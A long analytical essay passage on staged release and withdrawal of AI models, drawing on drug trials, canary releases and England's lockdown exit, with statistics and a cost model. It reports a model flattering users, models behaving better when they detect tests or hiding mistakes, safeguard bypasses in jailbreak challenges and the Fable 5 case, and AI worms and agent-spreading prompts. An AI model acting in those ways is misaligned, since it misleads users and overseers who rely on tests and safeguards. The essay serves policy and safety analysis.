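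European regulators issued a guideline after the London trial and revised it after the one in Rennes. Trials of new drugs now often have a simple gate. In *First-in-human study on the pharmacokinetics, safety, and tolerability of single escalating doses*, two volunteers took the drug, XT1061, before the others. The researchers watched them for 72 hours and enrolled the rest of the group only if neither had an intolerable reaction. "Intolerable" leaves some room for judgement, but the researchers had decided what to look for, and for how long, before anyone took the drug.

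### Gradual software rollout

Software companies often send a new version to a small share of machines, compare its crashes and errors with those of the old version, and stop the rollout if the new version does worse. Engineers call this a canary release, after the birds that miners carried to detect poisonous gas.

The security company CrowdStrike skipped this step on 19 July 2024, when it sent a faulty data file to Windows computers running its Falcon program. Falcon tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, which crashed 8.5 million computers by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand.

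CrowdStrike already let customers stage new versions of Falcon itself, but it did not stage these data files, which it sent out quickly to keep up with new attacks. In its review of the failure, the company promised to stage them from then on. If it had sent the file to 1% of those machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. When the file is sound, such a wait leaves 99% of customers without its protection for an hour. Defenders who have to wait for a new AI model go without its help for much longer.

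Staged deployment of AI differs from a canary release in two ways. Engineers usually pick canary machines at random or to represent the variety of machines in use, and those machines run the same version everyone else will get. In 2026, AI developers mostly picked early users because they trusted them or because those users could repair important software, and often gave them a version with fewer safeguards.

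Even a representative sample helps only if the developer measures the right thing. In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to its GPT-4o model on a small share of ChatGPT users. Those users seemed to like it, although some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update, found that the model now flattered people and encouraged bad ideas, and began to withdraw it within days. Because most people enjoy flattery, early users' approval was almost useless for detecting this harm, and none of OpenAI's release checks tested for flattery.

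### How much a quiet trial rules out

Suppose that each of n early users independently has a probability p of running into some harm, and that none of them does. The chance of such a quiet trial is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than one trial in twenty would show no harm. The table applies this to cohorts of different sizes. Its last column gives the chance of a harm that affects one user in a million appearing in the cohort.

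| Users, none harmed | Rules out rates above | People harmed at that rate among 100 million users | Chance of seeing a one-in-a-million harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 7 | 14 million | 0.002% |
| 200 | 1 in 67 | 1.5 million | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 30,000 | 1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 | 95% |

The rows for 20 and 200 roughly match the number of partners in the GPT-5.6 Sol preview and the number of organisations in Project Glasswing after its June expansion. They are too pessimistic for some harms, because an organisation can have thousands of employees who give the model many tasks a day. For a harm such as a coding agent occasionally deleting a customer's database, the number of tasks matters more than the number of organisations, and 200 organisations can easily run millions of tasks. But tasks at one company tend to be similar, so a million of them provide less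 information than a million independent tasks.

The bound also assumes that the developer hears about every harm. If it notices only a share d of them, the bound rises to 3/(dn). For example, if it notices one harm in ten, seeing none among 10,000 users rules out only rates above about 1 in 330. This matters more for AI than for drugs. A volunteer who falls ill in a hospital bed is hard to miss, but a company may not discover for months that someone has broken into its computers, and may never learn that the intruder used a particular model.

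The calculation leaves out harms that take longer to appear than the trial lasts. Both the GPT-5.6 Sol preview and the first stage of Gemini 4 Carbon lasted thirteen days. The Discord group that got into Mythos Preview on its launch day was still using it two weeks later, so thirteen days can be too short for a developer to stop even unauthorised use of its own system.

Small cohorts therefore reveal common failures but usually miss rare ones. That is enough for most products. If a chatbot gives one user in a million a badly wrong recipe, the developer can correct it after release. But the risk is much more serious if one user in a million could use the model to shut down a city's water supply, and no early cohort of realistic size could rule that out.

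### Who is missing from the first cohort

The 3/n rule applies only to people like those in the trial. Suppose that one member of the public in 10,000 would use a model to break into computers, and that vetting keeps all of these people out of the first cohort. A vetted cohort of a million users would show no break-ins, but the first 100 million public users would include 10,000 would-be attackers. Making the vetted cohort larger doesn't help, because vetting would still exclude the attackers.

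The London drug trial involved a similar error. The researchers calculated a safe human dose of TGN1412 from the far higher doses that monkeys had tolerated. Testing more monkeys would not have revealed that the drug was much more potent in people, which may be due to a subtle difference between the monkey and human versions of the drug's target.

Vetted users also often test a different version from the one the public will get. If a developer has lifted some safeguards for them, they have no reason to look for ways around those safeguards, and they can't report how often the public version will block harmless work. Amazon researchers found a way to bypass Fable 5's public safeguards, which users working without those safeguards would have been very unlikely to discover.

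Vetted users can reveal how capable the model is in skilled hands and what goes wrong when honest people use it. Glasswing's partners showed how quickly Mythos Preview finds flaws, which helps a developer judge how much damage an attacker could do. That is a reason to be careful about opening the next stage, but it doesn't show how many attackers will get through.

Supporters of staging can reply that developers can pay people to act as attackers instead of waiting for real ones. A red team tries to misuse a model at the developer's request, and a bug bounty pays anyone who finds a way to misuse it. The European Union's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists bounties among its methods for monitoring a model after release.

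This reply is largely right, and Anthropic's experience in early 2025 shows to what extent. The company invited people to attack a prototype of classifiers meant to stop a model from helping with weapons. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one. By the 3/n rule, the success rate among attackers of the same skill and persistence could still have been as high as 1.6%. Anthropic then put an updated version online that blocked fewer harmless requests. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

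One success in 339 is a rate of 0.3%, well below the earlier bound, although the two versions differed. But unlike most harms, a universal jailbreak can be published by the person who finds it. If each attacker has a 0.3% chance of success, a thousand attackers have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A developer therefore learns more from how many hours of skilled work it takes to find a jailbreak than from the share of testers who fail.

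Outside testers also need good access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that evaluators often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time. They add that the EU code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. The code is more specific about monitoring after release. Signatories should then give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They should not take legal action against evaluators who follow the rules, and should normally not delay publication by more than 30 business days.

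The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become more likely to distinguish test settings from real use. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the result overstates how safe it will be after release. This is less of a problem for a separate classifier, which blocks or passes a request regardless of whether the main model has detected a test. It is more serious for harms the model might cause without a malicious user, such as by hiding a mistake or exceeding its permissions. Early users have an advantage over a red team in revealing those harms because the model is doing real work for them.

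### When the epidemic models and England opened the next stage

In the preprint by Zhao and colleagues, officials release the next group when infections fall or, because infections are hard to count, when an antibody survey shows that enough people are immune. In their simulations, the share required was between 17% and 34%. It also depends on how contagious the disease is, so a government would have to estimate that before setting the threshold.

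The British government's 2021 plan for lifting England's lockdown used a different kind of gate. It had four steps, starting with the reopening of schools in March, and was due to end with nightclubs on 21 June. Before each step, ministers asked whether vaccination was going to plan, whether the vaccines were reducing hospital admissions and deaths, whether infections threatened to overwhelm hospitals, and whether a new variant had changed the risks. They left at least five weeks between steps because the effects of each step took about four weeks to show up in the data and businesses got a week's notice of the next.

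None of the four tests contained a number, but they could still hold up a step. In June the government decided that the Delta variant meant the last test was not met, and it put off the final step by four weeks. Infections were rising when that step came on 19 July, so the rule in the simulations would have required waiting. Ministers went ahead because most adults had some protection from a vaccine by then. An infection was much less likely to lead to hospital or death, so infections alone were the wrong measure for a gate.

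The five-week interval may be the most useful part of the English plan for AI developers. The government worked out how long its evidence would take to arrive and made the wait at least that long. A developer could do the same, although the length of the wait would depend on the harm. Crashes and accidental deletions appear within hours. A new jailbreak may spread online within days. Break-ins can stay hidden for months, which is too long to wait if rivals are close behind.

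A low count of observed attacks is also hard to interpret, because it can mean that the model is safe, that attackers don't have access yet, or that nobody has discovered the attacks. For cybersecurity, the number of known flaws without a patch is a better signal, since it measures what attackers could do with the model once they get it. Counting patches, like testing for antibodies, measures protection rather than damage. Anthropic's dashboard already publishes a version of this number for open-source software, though false alarms and unreported fixes make it imprecise.

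### Rules in Europe and the United States

Signatories to the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* promise to use appropriate safety measures. Its list of eight examples includes "gradually expanding access based on post-market monitoring", along with limiting access to vetted users and holding back the weights at first. A developer that opened its model to everybody at once could still comply if other measures kept the risk acceptable.

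The code comes closer to a stage gate in its rules on acceptable risk. Developers must define levels of risk for each serious danger, mainly by what the model can do. The levels must be measurable, and at least one must be a level the model has not yet reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin. It may release the model only if it finds the risk acceptable, and otherwise it must withhold, restrict or recall the model, as necessary. The code lets each developer choose the numbers, so two developers could set very different levels for the same danger.

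Developers must also tell the EU's AI Office which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their case for releasing the model. These conditions describe when to close access rather than when to widen it. Officials could check a condition such as "if anyone finds a universal jailbreak that takes less than ten hours to reproduce."

Companies don't have to sign the code and can show in other ways that they meet the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include ordering recalls, were due to begin on 2 August 2026 whether or not a company had signed, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

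The United States has concentrated on the first stage. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), asks officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber abilities. The framework would let developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with officials. The order explicitly does not authorise a compulsory licence.

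The 30 days are a maximum, and the order doesn't say what officials must find, or fail to find, before the partners get the model. The number was a compromise. An earlier draft allowed 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Neither figure seems to be based on an estimate of how long the evidence takes to arrive.

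The order's measurable threshold determines which models enter the process, not when they leave it. The director of the National Security Agency uses secret tests to set the level of cyber ability at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Keeping the tests secret is reasonable, because developers who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and the questions might give attackers ideas. It's harder to see why the rule for ending a stage should also be secret.

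The framework itself isn't public either. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House finished it in early August without disclosing the document, the measurements or the start date. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), which calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system despite the order's wording. The administration later declined to give key documents to a non-profit group that had sued for them, despite an agreement the two had reached in September (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework sets good conditions for opening the next stage.

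*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the plan would exempt lower-cost open models. This spares small developers a burden, and a voluntary American framework could do little about Chinese weights anyway. But nobody can recall downloaded weights, so a check before release would be more useful for open models than for hosted ones, at least for any that approached the threshold.

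The order also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and help distribute patches. The clearinghouse could count how many serious flaws remain unfixed across many companies, a figure no single developer has. That count could be a good signal for when to open the next stage, but the order doesn't connect the clearinghouse's figures to the release of any model.

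### What the developers require of themselves

The leading developers' safety frameworks set conditions for release, and these too are mostly matters of judgement. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires a model with "High" capability in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before the company deploys it. An internal group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide. Restricting access to trusted users can count as a safeguard. Google DeepMind's framework that year required a safety case, a written argument that the risk is low enough, before a model with a dangerous capability became generally available, and a company body had to judge that argument adequate.

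Anthropic's condition for releasing Mythos Preview's capability to the public was safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse, and the company launched Fable 5 in June on that basis. Most of the open-source flaws it had reported were still unpatched, so it was evidently not waiting for the repairs to finish, and the progress of the early users' work didn't decide the date.

That may have been sensible. If the safeguards hold, the public version doesn't help attackers much even while flaws remain unpatched, and honest users get the model months earlier. But if they fail, the damage depends on the flaws still unpatched. A gate that accounts for both would require stronger safeguards while many flaws are unpatched and could relax as they are fixed.

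OpenAI called its preview of GPT-5.6 Sol a step towards broader availability "in the coming weeks", the Associated Press reported, but its statement gave no condition for widening access. Google's second stage for Gemini 4 Carbon let in anyone who paid $100 a month. That may have kept demand within Google's computing capacity, but paying doesn't show that a user can be trusted.

None of these public documents sets a numerical threshold for giving the next cohort access. Setting one would not be very hard. For a model like Mythos Preview, a developer could promise to widen access once the makers of the most widely used programs had released patches for 80% of the confirmed critical flaws, and skilled testers had spent 3,000 hours on the public version without finding a universal jailbreak. People could dispute the figures, but users could plan around them and critics could check whether the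 company had kept its promise.

The usual objection to numerical targets is that people start to work towards the number instead of the goal. A company could reach 80% by classing difficult flaws as less than critical, or fill the 3,000 hours with weak testers. Independent evaluators would make both harder. A fixed gate can also become obsolete, as infection numbers did in England once people had vaccines. A gate based on patches would become obsolete if an equally capable open-weight model appeared. The promise would need a clause that reopens the decision if that happens, and the developer would need to check for such a model as often as it counts patches.

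## What can be withdrawn or fixed after release

A developer that opens a stage too early can close it again if it hosts the model, by no longer answering people's requests, just as a government can order people to stay at home again. But neither withdrawal nor a second lockdown can reverse the consequences, which are infections after a lockdown is lifted, and the harm people do with a model or the knowledge they gain from it after a release. Premise 5 is that nobody can easily undo opening a stage too early, so caution must come before release. It doesn't distinguish the release from its consequences.

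### When harm continues after access ends

A second lockdown doesn't stop infections immediately, because infected people still meet others. Suppose that under lockdown each case leads directly to m others on average. Those lead to m² more, and so on. If m is below 1, the total number of further cases from one new case is

m + m² + m³ + … = m/(1 − m)

The lockdown in Rampini's model cuts contacts by 75%, which lowers the reproduction number from 2.4 to 0.6 while nearly everyone is still susceptible. Each new case on the day the lockdown returned would therefore eventually lead to 1.5 more. With a weaker lockdown that lowered the reproduction number only to 0.9, each would lead to nine more. If the number stayed at 1 or above, the outbreak would not shrink until enough people had become immune.

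For AI, m is the number of further harmful acts that one act causes after the developer has ended access. It is probably close to zero for most misuse. An intruder who used a model to break into a hospital's computers may keep stealing records, but one break-in doesn't usually cause another elsewhere. Stolen passwords raise m somewhat, and programs that copy themselves can raise it above 1.

When m is near zero, withdrawing the model works better than a second lockdown. Withdrawal stops new misuse as soon as it takes effect, leaving only what people have already done, started or learned.

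### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Before that, the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. A person close to Anthropic said the government had approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

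The government changed its position after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said officials had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, which might take a few weeks.

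On Friday 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. In his letter, he cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use them. Anthropic then needed a licence to give any foreign national access, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time and announced late that night that it was cutting off all customers worldwide. The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as their requests arrived, so Americans lost access to the models too.

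Anthropic objected to the directive in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that the bypass had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It did not think that a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people had access to. It argued that applying that standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments", but accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

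Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to protect anyone from this bypass. The government could still reasonably worry about what else the model would do. The underlying model was far better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting flaws, and officials who learned of one gap in its safeguards could not immediately know whether a worse one existed. They might have been less worried if developers and governments had already agreed on a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others during the suspension.

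In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, and Anthropic began restoring Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. The government could approve its users by name, which was not possible for Fable 5's users. The exemption also covered the approved users' foreign employees, so nobody had to check nationality.

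The US government lifted the controls on Anthropic's advanced AI models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with officials on procedures for these and future models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well it handles other techniques. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Claude Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead, so programmers still can't use Fable 5 for some of their routine work.

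Ending access took a few hours, but restoring it took almost 19 days. A developer can cut everyone off before it knows how serious a problem is, but to restore access it has to investigate, build and test a fix and, in this case, persuade a government.

The suspension disrupted businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every sales platform, coding tool and automated agent that might call the models, then switch it off or redirect it. Before changing to another model, companies also had to check their promises to customers and any rules for their industry. Anthropic's older models stayed available. Customers had had only three days to start relying on the new one, so the same order a year after launch would have caused far more disruption.

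One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that such a challenge might succeed because the Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. If courts apply that view to AI, the government will need another legal basis for ordering a recall, though a developer can still withdraw its own model.

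Some European lawmakers worried instead about Washington's power to shut off access, which they called a "kill switch", and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. Hosted access allows a quick recall, but it also lets the developer's government cut off a hospital or bank abroad.

### Measures short of withdrawal

A developer often has less drastic options than a full recall. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts them into five groups. The situations in the last column are illustrations.

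| Measure | Examples | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block suspected abusers, or keep only an approved list | The developer knows which accounts are dangerous, or which are safe |
| Limit frequency | Cap requests per hour, users or connected applications | Someone is producing propaganda in bulk |
| Restrict capabilities or features | Filter answers, stop customers from training the model further, limit what it does unsupervised | The model reveals dangerous biological designs |
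| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut off web browsing and other tools | The model proves unreliable in a power station |
| Shut down | Remove the model from sale, switch off its computers, or delete it | The cause is unknown and the harm could be severe |

Developers can combine these measures. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, a company raises its limit on hourly requests, which makes the model much more useful for running automated agents. Some users then run a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except previously approved customers whose work is critical to safety, such as emergency services. Most users keep the model but can't use it as heavily.

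Limiting a model to an approved list of customers isn't always safe. In another scenario, attackers use a leaked model to get around the safeguards on a stronger hosted one. The company considers keeping the stronger model available to trusted customers, but decides that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws the model from everybody.

O'Brien and colleagues also recommend deciding before an incident what evidence will trigger each measure and who has the authority to act. In a third scenario, a model starts misbehaving at one in the morning, and the security team has identified a serious problem by five. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader shuts the model down without waiting for approval. Without that authority, the team leader might have to wait hours for a decision, even though the shutdown takes only minutes to carry out.

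Developers also need to prepare their customers. They can agree on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff, and write the right to restrict a model into their contracts. Without this preparation, a sudden shutdown could lead to deaths in some industries. A company may also be slow to restrict a model for fear of losing customers to less cautious competitors, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that regulation or shared industry standards may have to support such decisions.

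The government was concerned about Fable 5's ability to find and exploit software flaws, so restricting that capability was the natural response. Anthropic could perhaps have sent a much wider range of coding requests to Opus 4.8 while it built the new classifier, which would have annoyed programmers without affecting other users. The order ruled this out by restricting who could use the model, whatever they used it for.

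### Rolling back and retiring GPT-4o

OpenAI's withdrawal of the overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 was much less disruptive, because the company could restore the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours because a faster change might have caused new faults.

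The prompt change quickly fixed part of the problem, and the slower rollback fixed it more thoroughly. Together they shortened users' exposure while keeping ChatGPT available, and most people probably noticed only that it had become less flattering. But the update had also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, and restoring the old model could not undo what people had done on the updated model's advice.

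OpenAI found GPT-4o much harder to remove once people were attached to it. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users got no transition period (Willison, 2025). Many protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. Sam Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 of the protest posts. About 13% described dependence on GPT-4o for work, and about 27% expressed an emotional attachment to it. One business owner called the sudden loss "a huge blow". The posts came from only 381 accounts, all writing in English, and people who were happy with the change had little reason to use the hashtag, so the percentages describe the protest rather than ChatGPT users in general.

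OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This probably understates how many people wanted to keep it, since free users had lost the option in August. Even so, 0.1% of 100 million daily users would be 100,000 people. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026) that some users tried to build imitations before the deadline.

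By then, GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 641 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). From 61,846 posts, Wu concludes that a technically newer model may fail to replace what people valued in the old one, and that developers should consider this when they plan a retirement. That is good advice, but in an emergency, two weeks' notice would also give attackers two more weeks with the model.

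When users' attachment to a model is itself the danger, the stronger it grows, the more resistance a developer will meet in trying to correct it. OpenAI counted lower "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model designed to be emotionally responsive can lead its users to oppose its removal. Many protesters also had ordinary reasons, such as a preferred writing style or a working routine, so resistance alone doesn't show that a model has harmed anyone.

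A partial restriction also drew complaints. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, regardless of which model the user had chosen. This kept GPT-4o available for most purposes and restricted it where the company saw the most risk, but it removed what mattered most to people who valued emotional conversations with GPT-4o.

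OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT users but left access unchanged for developers who connect their own software to its models. Wu notes that these developers could still use an unchanging version from November 2024. OpenAI's systems already separated the two groups, whereas Anthropic's could not separate Americans from foreigners. An AI developer can withdraw a model from one group only if its systems already record who belongs to that group. Staged deployment creates some of these records, because a developer that admits people in cohorts knows which cohort each account belongs to.

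### What withdrawal cannot reach

A developer can't withdraw weights that someone has downloaded or stolen, or answers that a rival has already collected for distillation. It can't fix copied weights either, because whoever holds them can refuse the new version. O'Brien and colleagues therefore limit their framework to hosted models.

Exploits and knowledge also remain after a model is withdrawn. An attacker who has already used the model to write a working exploit no longer needs the model, so the danger declines only as patches spread. Defenders keep the patches they have already made, but they can no longer use the model to find or repair other flaws. Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks in June, and anyone who had obtained an exploit before then could have kept using it during that time.

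Dangerous biological knowledge can't be patched in the same way. If someone has already circulated the design of a new pathogen, the developer can't contain it. Restricting the model can still stop other people from getting similar designs from it, so withdrawal can be worthwhile even after an irreversible mistake.

Some harm to people is permanent, such as a patient's death during an attack on a hospital's computers, even if the hospital can rebuild them. Withdrawing an AI system can also cause harm, as lockdowns do, when a business loses a tool it depends on or a lonely person loses a companion.

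Self-spreading programs and prompts are the closest parallel to an infection. In 2017, the WannaCry worm disrupted critical infrastructure in 150 countries by exploiting a single flaw, so one patch was enough to protect a machine from it.

Researchers at the University of Toronto have built a prototype worm that uses an AI model to look for a different way into each machine. It exploited nearly three-quarters of a simulated corporate network in a week, according to Goldman (2026). The research group CleverHans explains that patching one flaw can't stop such a worm, because the worm can find others. The experiment shows that this kind of spread is possible, but not how far the worm would get against real defenders who noticed it and disconnected machines.

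A developer's options against a worm depend on where its AI model runs. If the worm had to send requests to a hosted model, the developer could cut off the accounts it used. The worm could then no longer plan new attacks, and m would probably fall sharply. The Toronto worm instead runs open-weight models on the machines it has taken over, so no company can switch it off. After a recall, infected machines could go on infecting others, and m would stay the same.

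Malicious text can also spread, as *AgentWorm* (2026) demonstrated with prompts that each affected AI agent helps pass to others. Withdrawing the model behind the agents would stop the spread for a time. But if the text remained in messages or stored files and the developer restored the model unchanged, the spread could start again, much as an epidemic can after a lockdown. Fixing the model so that agents ignored the text would do more than temporarily withdrawing it. On a hosted model, the fix would protect every agent at once, faster than any vaccination campaign could protect a population.

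Such a fix would not help with models that run on people's own devices. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers warned that small AI models might soon be able to copy themselves onto internet-connected televisions and appliances, according to CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* (2026). Owners and manufacturers would have to disconnect or repair the infected devices to stop such a worm.

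## How much staging is worth when access can be withdrawn

Starting with a small group protects fewer people if the developer can end everyone's access within an hour than if doing so takes weeks. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how large the difference is. At first, the model covers only flaws that stop doing harm once access ends.

### Harm during the withdrawal lag

Suppose that an AI model has a flaw that does an average harm of h per user-day (one person using the model for one day), after subtracting any good the flawed model does. The developer notices the flaw after q user-days of use and ends access L days later, so L is the withdrawal lag. The total harm if all N users get the model at once, or if only n users get it at first, is

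everyone at once: h(q + NL)

small group first: h(q + nL)

Staging reduces harm by hL(N − n), all of it during the withdrawal lag. The harm before the developer notices the flaw is hq in both cases, though it accumulates more slowly with a small group.

Suppose an AI system has 100 million users, a first group of one million, and a flaw that the developer notices after 10 million user-days. The first group would reach that much use in ten days, and the whole population in about two and a half hours. If the developer then takes three days to end access, releasing to everyone leads to 310 million user-days of harmful use, compared with 13 million when starting with the small group. If ending access takes only an hour, the totals are about 14.2 million and 10.0 million, so most of the benefit of staging disappears.

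In practice, the lag before a model is withdrawn varies. OpenAI took about two days to restore the old GPT-4o. Anthropic cut off Fable 5 within hours of the government's order, but the lag also includes the time people spend deciding whether to act.

### The cost of waiting

If the model turns out to be sound, staging has kept most people waiting for nothing. Let b be the benefit of one user-day with a sound model, p the probability of a flaw, and T the length of the stage in days. Staging saves phL on average for each person who waits and costs that person (1 − p)bT, so it pays roughly when

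phL > (1 − p)bT

With a 5% chance of a flaw, a ten-day stage and a three-day lag, staging is worthwhile only if h is more than about 63 times b. If a day's access is worth $1 to the average user, the flaw would have to do more than about $63 of harm per user per day, or $6.3 billion a day across 100 million users. The table shows how this threshold changes with the lag.

| Withdrawal lag | Harmful use, everyone at once (user-days) | Harmful use, one million first (user-days) | Harm h above which staging pays |
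|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 14.2 million | 10.0 million | 4,560b |
| 1 day | 110 million | 11 million | 190b |
| 3 days | 310 million | 13 million | 63b |
| 30 days | 3,010 million | 40 million | 6.3b |

The condition slightly overstates the value of staging. If there is a flaw, the small group takes longer to find it, so everyone also gets the repaired version later. Counting that delay raises the 63 to about 67.

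A developer can do much better by choosing a different group size. A group of n users needs q/n days to reveal the flaw, so a larger group allows a shorter stage but exposes more people during the lag. The expected cost is lowest when

n = √((1 − p)bqN / (phL))

If h is 100 times b and the lag is three days, the best first stage has about eight million users and lasts about 30 hours. The expected loss is then equivalent to about 0.28 billion user-days of benefit, compared with 1.0 billion for a first stage of one million users lasting ten days and 1.55 billion for no staging. If the flaw were a hundred times as harmful, the best first group would be a tenth as large.

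This result assumes that eight million people reveal as much in 30 hours as one million do in ten days, which is wrong for harms that take more than 30 hours to appear.

### Changing the assumptions

The model assumes the first group finds every flaw during the stage. If vetted users never trigger a flaw that the public would, staging doesn't reduce the harm, because the developer releases the AI to everyone after ten days and the same harm follows. If the first group has an even chance of revealing the flaw, the required harm doubles to about 127 times b. The first group may also miss a rare flaw. One that takes a billion user-days to notice would take a million people nearly three years to find.

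Harm may also rise faster than use, as deaths do when an epidemic fills the hospitals. For example, thousands of simultaneous break-ins could overwhelm the people who repair computer systems. Suppose the harm per user-day is proportional to the number of users and reaches h when everyone has access. A user-day in a group of one million then does a hundredth as much harm as a user-day at full access, so staging also reduces the damage done before the developer notices the flaw. With a one-hour lag, the required harm falls from 4,560 to about 1,340 times b. However, a flaw that does a hundredth of the harm is easier to miss.

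Some consequences remain after a developer withdraws access. For example, a flaw might let users extract the design of a pathogen, with a chance of 1 in 100 million per user-day that someone does. With a three-day lag in withdrawing access, releasing to everyone gives a 95% chance that the design gets out, while starting with a million users gives a 12% chance. With a one-hour lag, the chances are about 13% for releasing to everyone and 10% for starting with a million users, so fast withdrawal alone again provides most of the reduction in risk. Neither staging nor fast withdrawal helps much if the chance is 1 in a million per user-day, because someone will almost certainly extract the design before the developer notices the flaw.

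With open weights, the lag lasts as long as people keep using the flawed copies. If they did so for a year, a ten-day trial on the developer's own computers would be worthwhile even if the flaw did about half as much harm per user-day as a sound model does good. Many honest users would install a corrected version sooner, but attackers would have no reason to.

The model so far leaves out the main idea borrowed from the epidemics, which is that the first group makes later release safer. Suppose now that a model works as intended but attackers can misuse it, and that the average harm from misuse is c per user-day. While c is larger than b, opening the model to the public does more harm than good. If the first group's repairs remove a share f of that harm during the stage, release becomes worthwhile once (1 − f)c is below b. A stage of that length is therefore useful and sufficient if

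b < c < b/(1 − f)

If repairs remove 80% of the harm from misuse, the condition holds when that harm starts at between 1 and 5 times the benefit. If they remove 12%, the share of reported flaws with a known patch on Anthropic's dashboard in November, it holds only between 1 and about 1.14 times. More harmful models would need a longer stage. The number of patches is a crude measure of the harm they prevent, but the example shows that early access must lead to a lot of repair before it justifies a delay on its own. The condition does not depend on the withdrawal lag, because quick withdrawal can't replace repairs that nobody has made.

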